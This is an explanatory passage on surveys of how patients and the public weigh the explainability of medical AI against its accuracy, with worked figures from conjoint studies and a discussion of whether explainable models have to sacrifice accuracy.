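Participants wanted explanations to correct errors and to learn how to improve a credit score, and some felt that an explanation shows respect. The last two benefits can't be measured in percentage points of accuracy, because they matter just as much to people the system has judged correctly.

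### How a conjoint survey weighs features

A conjoint survey doesn't ask people directly how important an explanation is. The patients with macular disease ranked whole packages, but in the more common version people choose one of several invented systems, then choose again from a new set with different features. Someone who picks an explained system over a more accurate one has shown which they value more in that combination. After many such choices, a statistical model finds the score for each feature that best predicts what people picked. In the standard model, the chance of choosing system *j* is

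$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ is the sum of the scores of that system's features, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, and the sum below the line covers all the systems on offer. The weight of a feature is, roughly, the difference between its best and worst option as a share of all such differences.

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) used this method with a representative sample of 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 rounds, respondents chose one of three AI systems for a hospital or rejected all three. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore.

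| Feature, from worst to best option | Gain in score, Denmark | Weight, Denmark | Weight, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible: AI → doctor | 3.80 | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Explanation: none → as good as a doctor's | 1.94 | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Test for discrimination: no → yes | 1.20 | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy: equal to a doctor's → much better | 0.59 | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Task: treatment → diagnosis (Denmark) | 0.25 | 3.0% | about 5% |
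| Used for: all illnesses → less severe ones (Denmark) | 0.12 | 1.5% | about 11% |

A system that matches a doctor in both accuracy and explanation has a total score 1.36 higher than an otherwise identical system that is much more accurate but explains nothing. A person with the average Danish scores would therefore choose the first system about 80% of the time. Even an explanation worse than a doctor's raised a system's score by 0.57 compared with none, almost as much as going from equal to much better accuracy.

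The explanation raised the score 3.3 times as much as the largest gain in accuracy, but this ratio can't be reliably converted into percentage points of accuracy. Ploug and colleagues described accuracy only in words, so we don't know how large a gain respondents took "much better" to mean. If they took it to mean 3 percentage points, the explanation would be worth about 10 points, and if they took it to mean 10, it would be worth 33. The conversion also assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same, whereas the step from equal to somewhat better raised the score more than the step from somewhat better to much better.

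The low weight on accuracy also depends on which systems people could choose from. No system in either survey performed worse than a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals wouldn't introduce a system that did, and they acknowledge that including such systems would probably have changed the result. They also cite a study in which industry experts choosing AI for aircraft turbine maintenance gave performance a weight of 61% and explainability 20%.

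### Matching the jurors' choice

The Danish scores can also show how the average respondent would have voted on the juries' systems. System B corresponds roughly to an AI that is as accurate as a doctor but harder to understand, and system C to one that is much more accurate but unexplained. Their total scores are nearly the same (−0.59 and −0.57), which implies an even split. In the medical scenarios, however, jurors cast 64 of their 72 votes for C and 7 for B.

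The difference is still large, but smaller than the weights suggest. Danes clearly preferred an explanation as good as a doctor's over the other two levels in the survey. The jurors, however, could get a full explanation only from a system less accurate than human experts, and hardly any of them wanted such a system for a medical decision. Deliberation, the medical witnesses and how the Danes understood "much better" may account for part of the remaining gap.

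Hospital patients faced a choice closer to the first Danish example. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Among those who answered the question, 70% preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions people can follow to one with "a higher accuracy" whose decisions nobody can follow. The share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America. The patients weren't a random sample, and the question gave no accuracy figures. Since both systems sounded accurate, patients may have thought they would lose little by giving up the more accurate one.

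### When the AI may be worse than a doctor

An American survey shows how much the range of options matters. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist.

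| Change in the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner instead of worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |

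Over the full range, performance had the largest effect of any feature. But more than half of that effect came from moving from the worst option to the level of a general practitioner. Going from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present. If Bracic and colleagues had left out the worst option, as the Danish survey did, they would probably have concluded that people care more about human oversight than about accuracy.

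The survey didn't include explanation among the features, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up for it. But together with the jurors' near-total rejection of system A for medical uses, the survey suggests that people first want an AI to be as good as a doctor, and that once it is, many would give up further gains in accuracy for a good explanation.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) reports a survey of skin cancer patients that fits this pattern less well. Patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy a weight of 20.6%, even though some of the systems on offer were worse than the average dermatologist. About 42% would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could follow its assessment. However, the range of explanations was unusually wide. The worst option was an AI that had not been shown to use medically relevant parts of the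 image, which would also give anyone reason to doubt its accuracy.

### Higher stakes make people want both

Asking people whether they want explanations gives a misleading picture if the question omits what they would give up for them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't measure what they would give up for it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked the question with and without a trade-off against accuracy in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which covers seven studies with 2,475 people.

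Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated how important it is to understand an AI's decisions in various uses, and the average was 3.7 out of 5 in both countries. An earlier American sample rated explanations among the most important for parole decisions and least important for organising pictures. Another 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average fell only slightly as accuracy rose and stayed above 3.7 at every level, so people didn't treat an explanation as merely a substitute for accuracy.

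In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, with scores of −0.36 and −0.32, where 0 is the midpoint. Judging by the test statistics, these averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have leaned towards explainability.

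The slider has no units, so these scores don't convert into percentage points either. Taken literally, its midpoint would mean an AI that is half accurate, which hardly anyone would want for distributing vaccines, one of the five uses in the study. So people probably used the slider to express a general priority. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have favoured accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

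The researchers also varied the stakes within each use. When people rated explanations alone, high stakes raised the importance they gave them by 0.85 points on the five-point scale. When people had to choose between accuracy and explanation, high stakes moved them further towards accuracy, by 0.42 points in the smaller study and 0.28 in the larger one. Someone facing a serious decision can want both accuracy and an explanation more, and still care most about the decision being right. The effect was very small in the larger study, where each person saw only one level of stakes, so people may not take the stakes into account unless they have another level to compare.

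Toh and colleagues contrast their results from Singapore with this American preference for accuracy. But the surveys' questions were too different to show a difference between the countries. The least accurate AI in the Singapore survey was as good as a doctor, while one end of the American survey's slider represented an AI with no accuracy at all.

### Does an explanation have to cost accuracy?

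All of these choices assume that the most accurate system can't also be easy to explain, which researchers dispute. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a complex model has an advantage only if the pattern it must learn is complex, and that simple models are sometimes about as accurate in healthcare. In those cases developers should use the simple model, because people value explanations at every level of accuracy and would give up little or no accuracy to get them. The jurors' votes are therefore weak grounds for using an unexplained medical system unless its developer has compared its accuracy with that of a simpler one.

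Developers can also keep the complex model and add a simpler one that imitates it, which is one of the proposed solutions Woodruff and colleagues list. This preserves accuracy but gives a weaker explanation. If the imitation matches the original in 90% of cases, in the other 10% its reasons support a different answer from the one the person received. Those reasons would be little use in an appeal. They also wouldn't meet the jurors' definition of a full explanation, which required that people could trace the system's own reasoning. The standard in the Danish survey was only an explanation as good as a doctor's, and doctors can't give a complete account of their reasoning either.

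van der Veer and colleagues suggest another option, which is to run a simple and a complex model side by side and show users both results. Suppose the simple one is wrong in 15% of yes-or-no cases and the complex one in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They would then agree in about 82% of cases, and fewer than 1% of those shared answers would be wrong. Most people would get an accurate answer with an explanation from the simple model, and they would have to choose between accuracy and explanation only in the remaining 18%.

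In practice, both models are likely to get difficult cases wrong. If the simple model made all of the complex model's errors plus some others, the two would agree in 90% of cases, and 5.6% of those shared answers would be wrong. Agreement would then be no evidence that an answer is right, and the simple model would provide a clear explanation for each of the complex model's mistakes.
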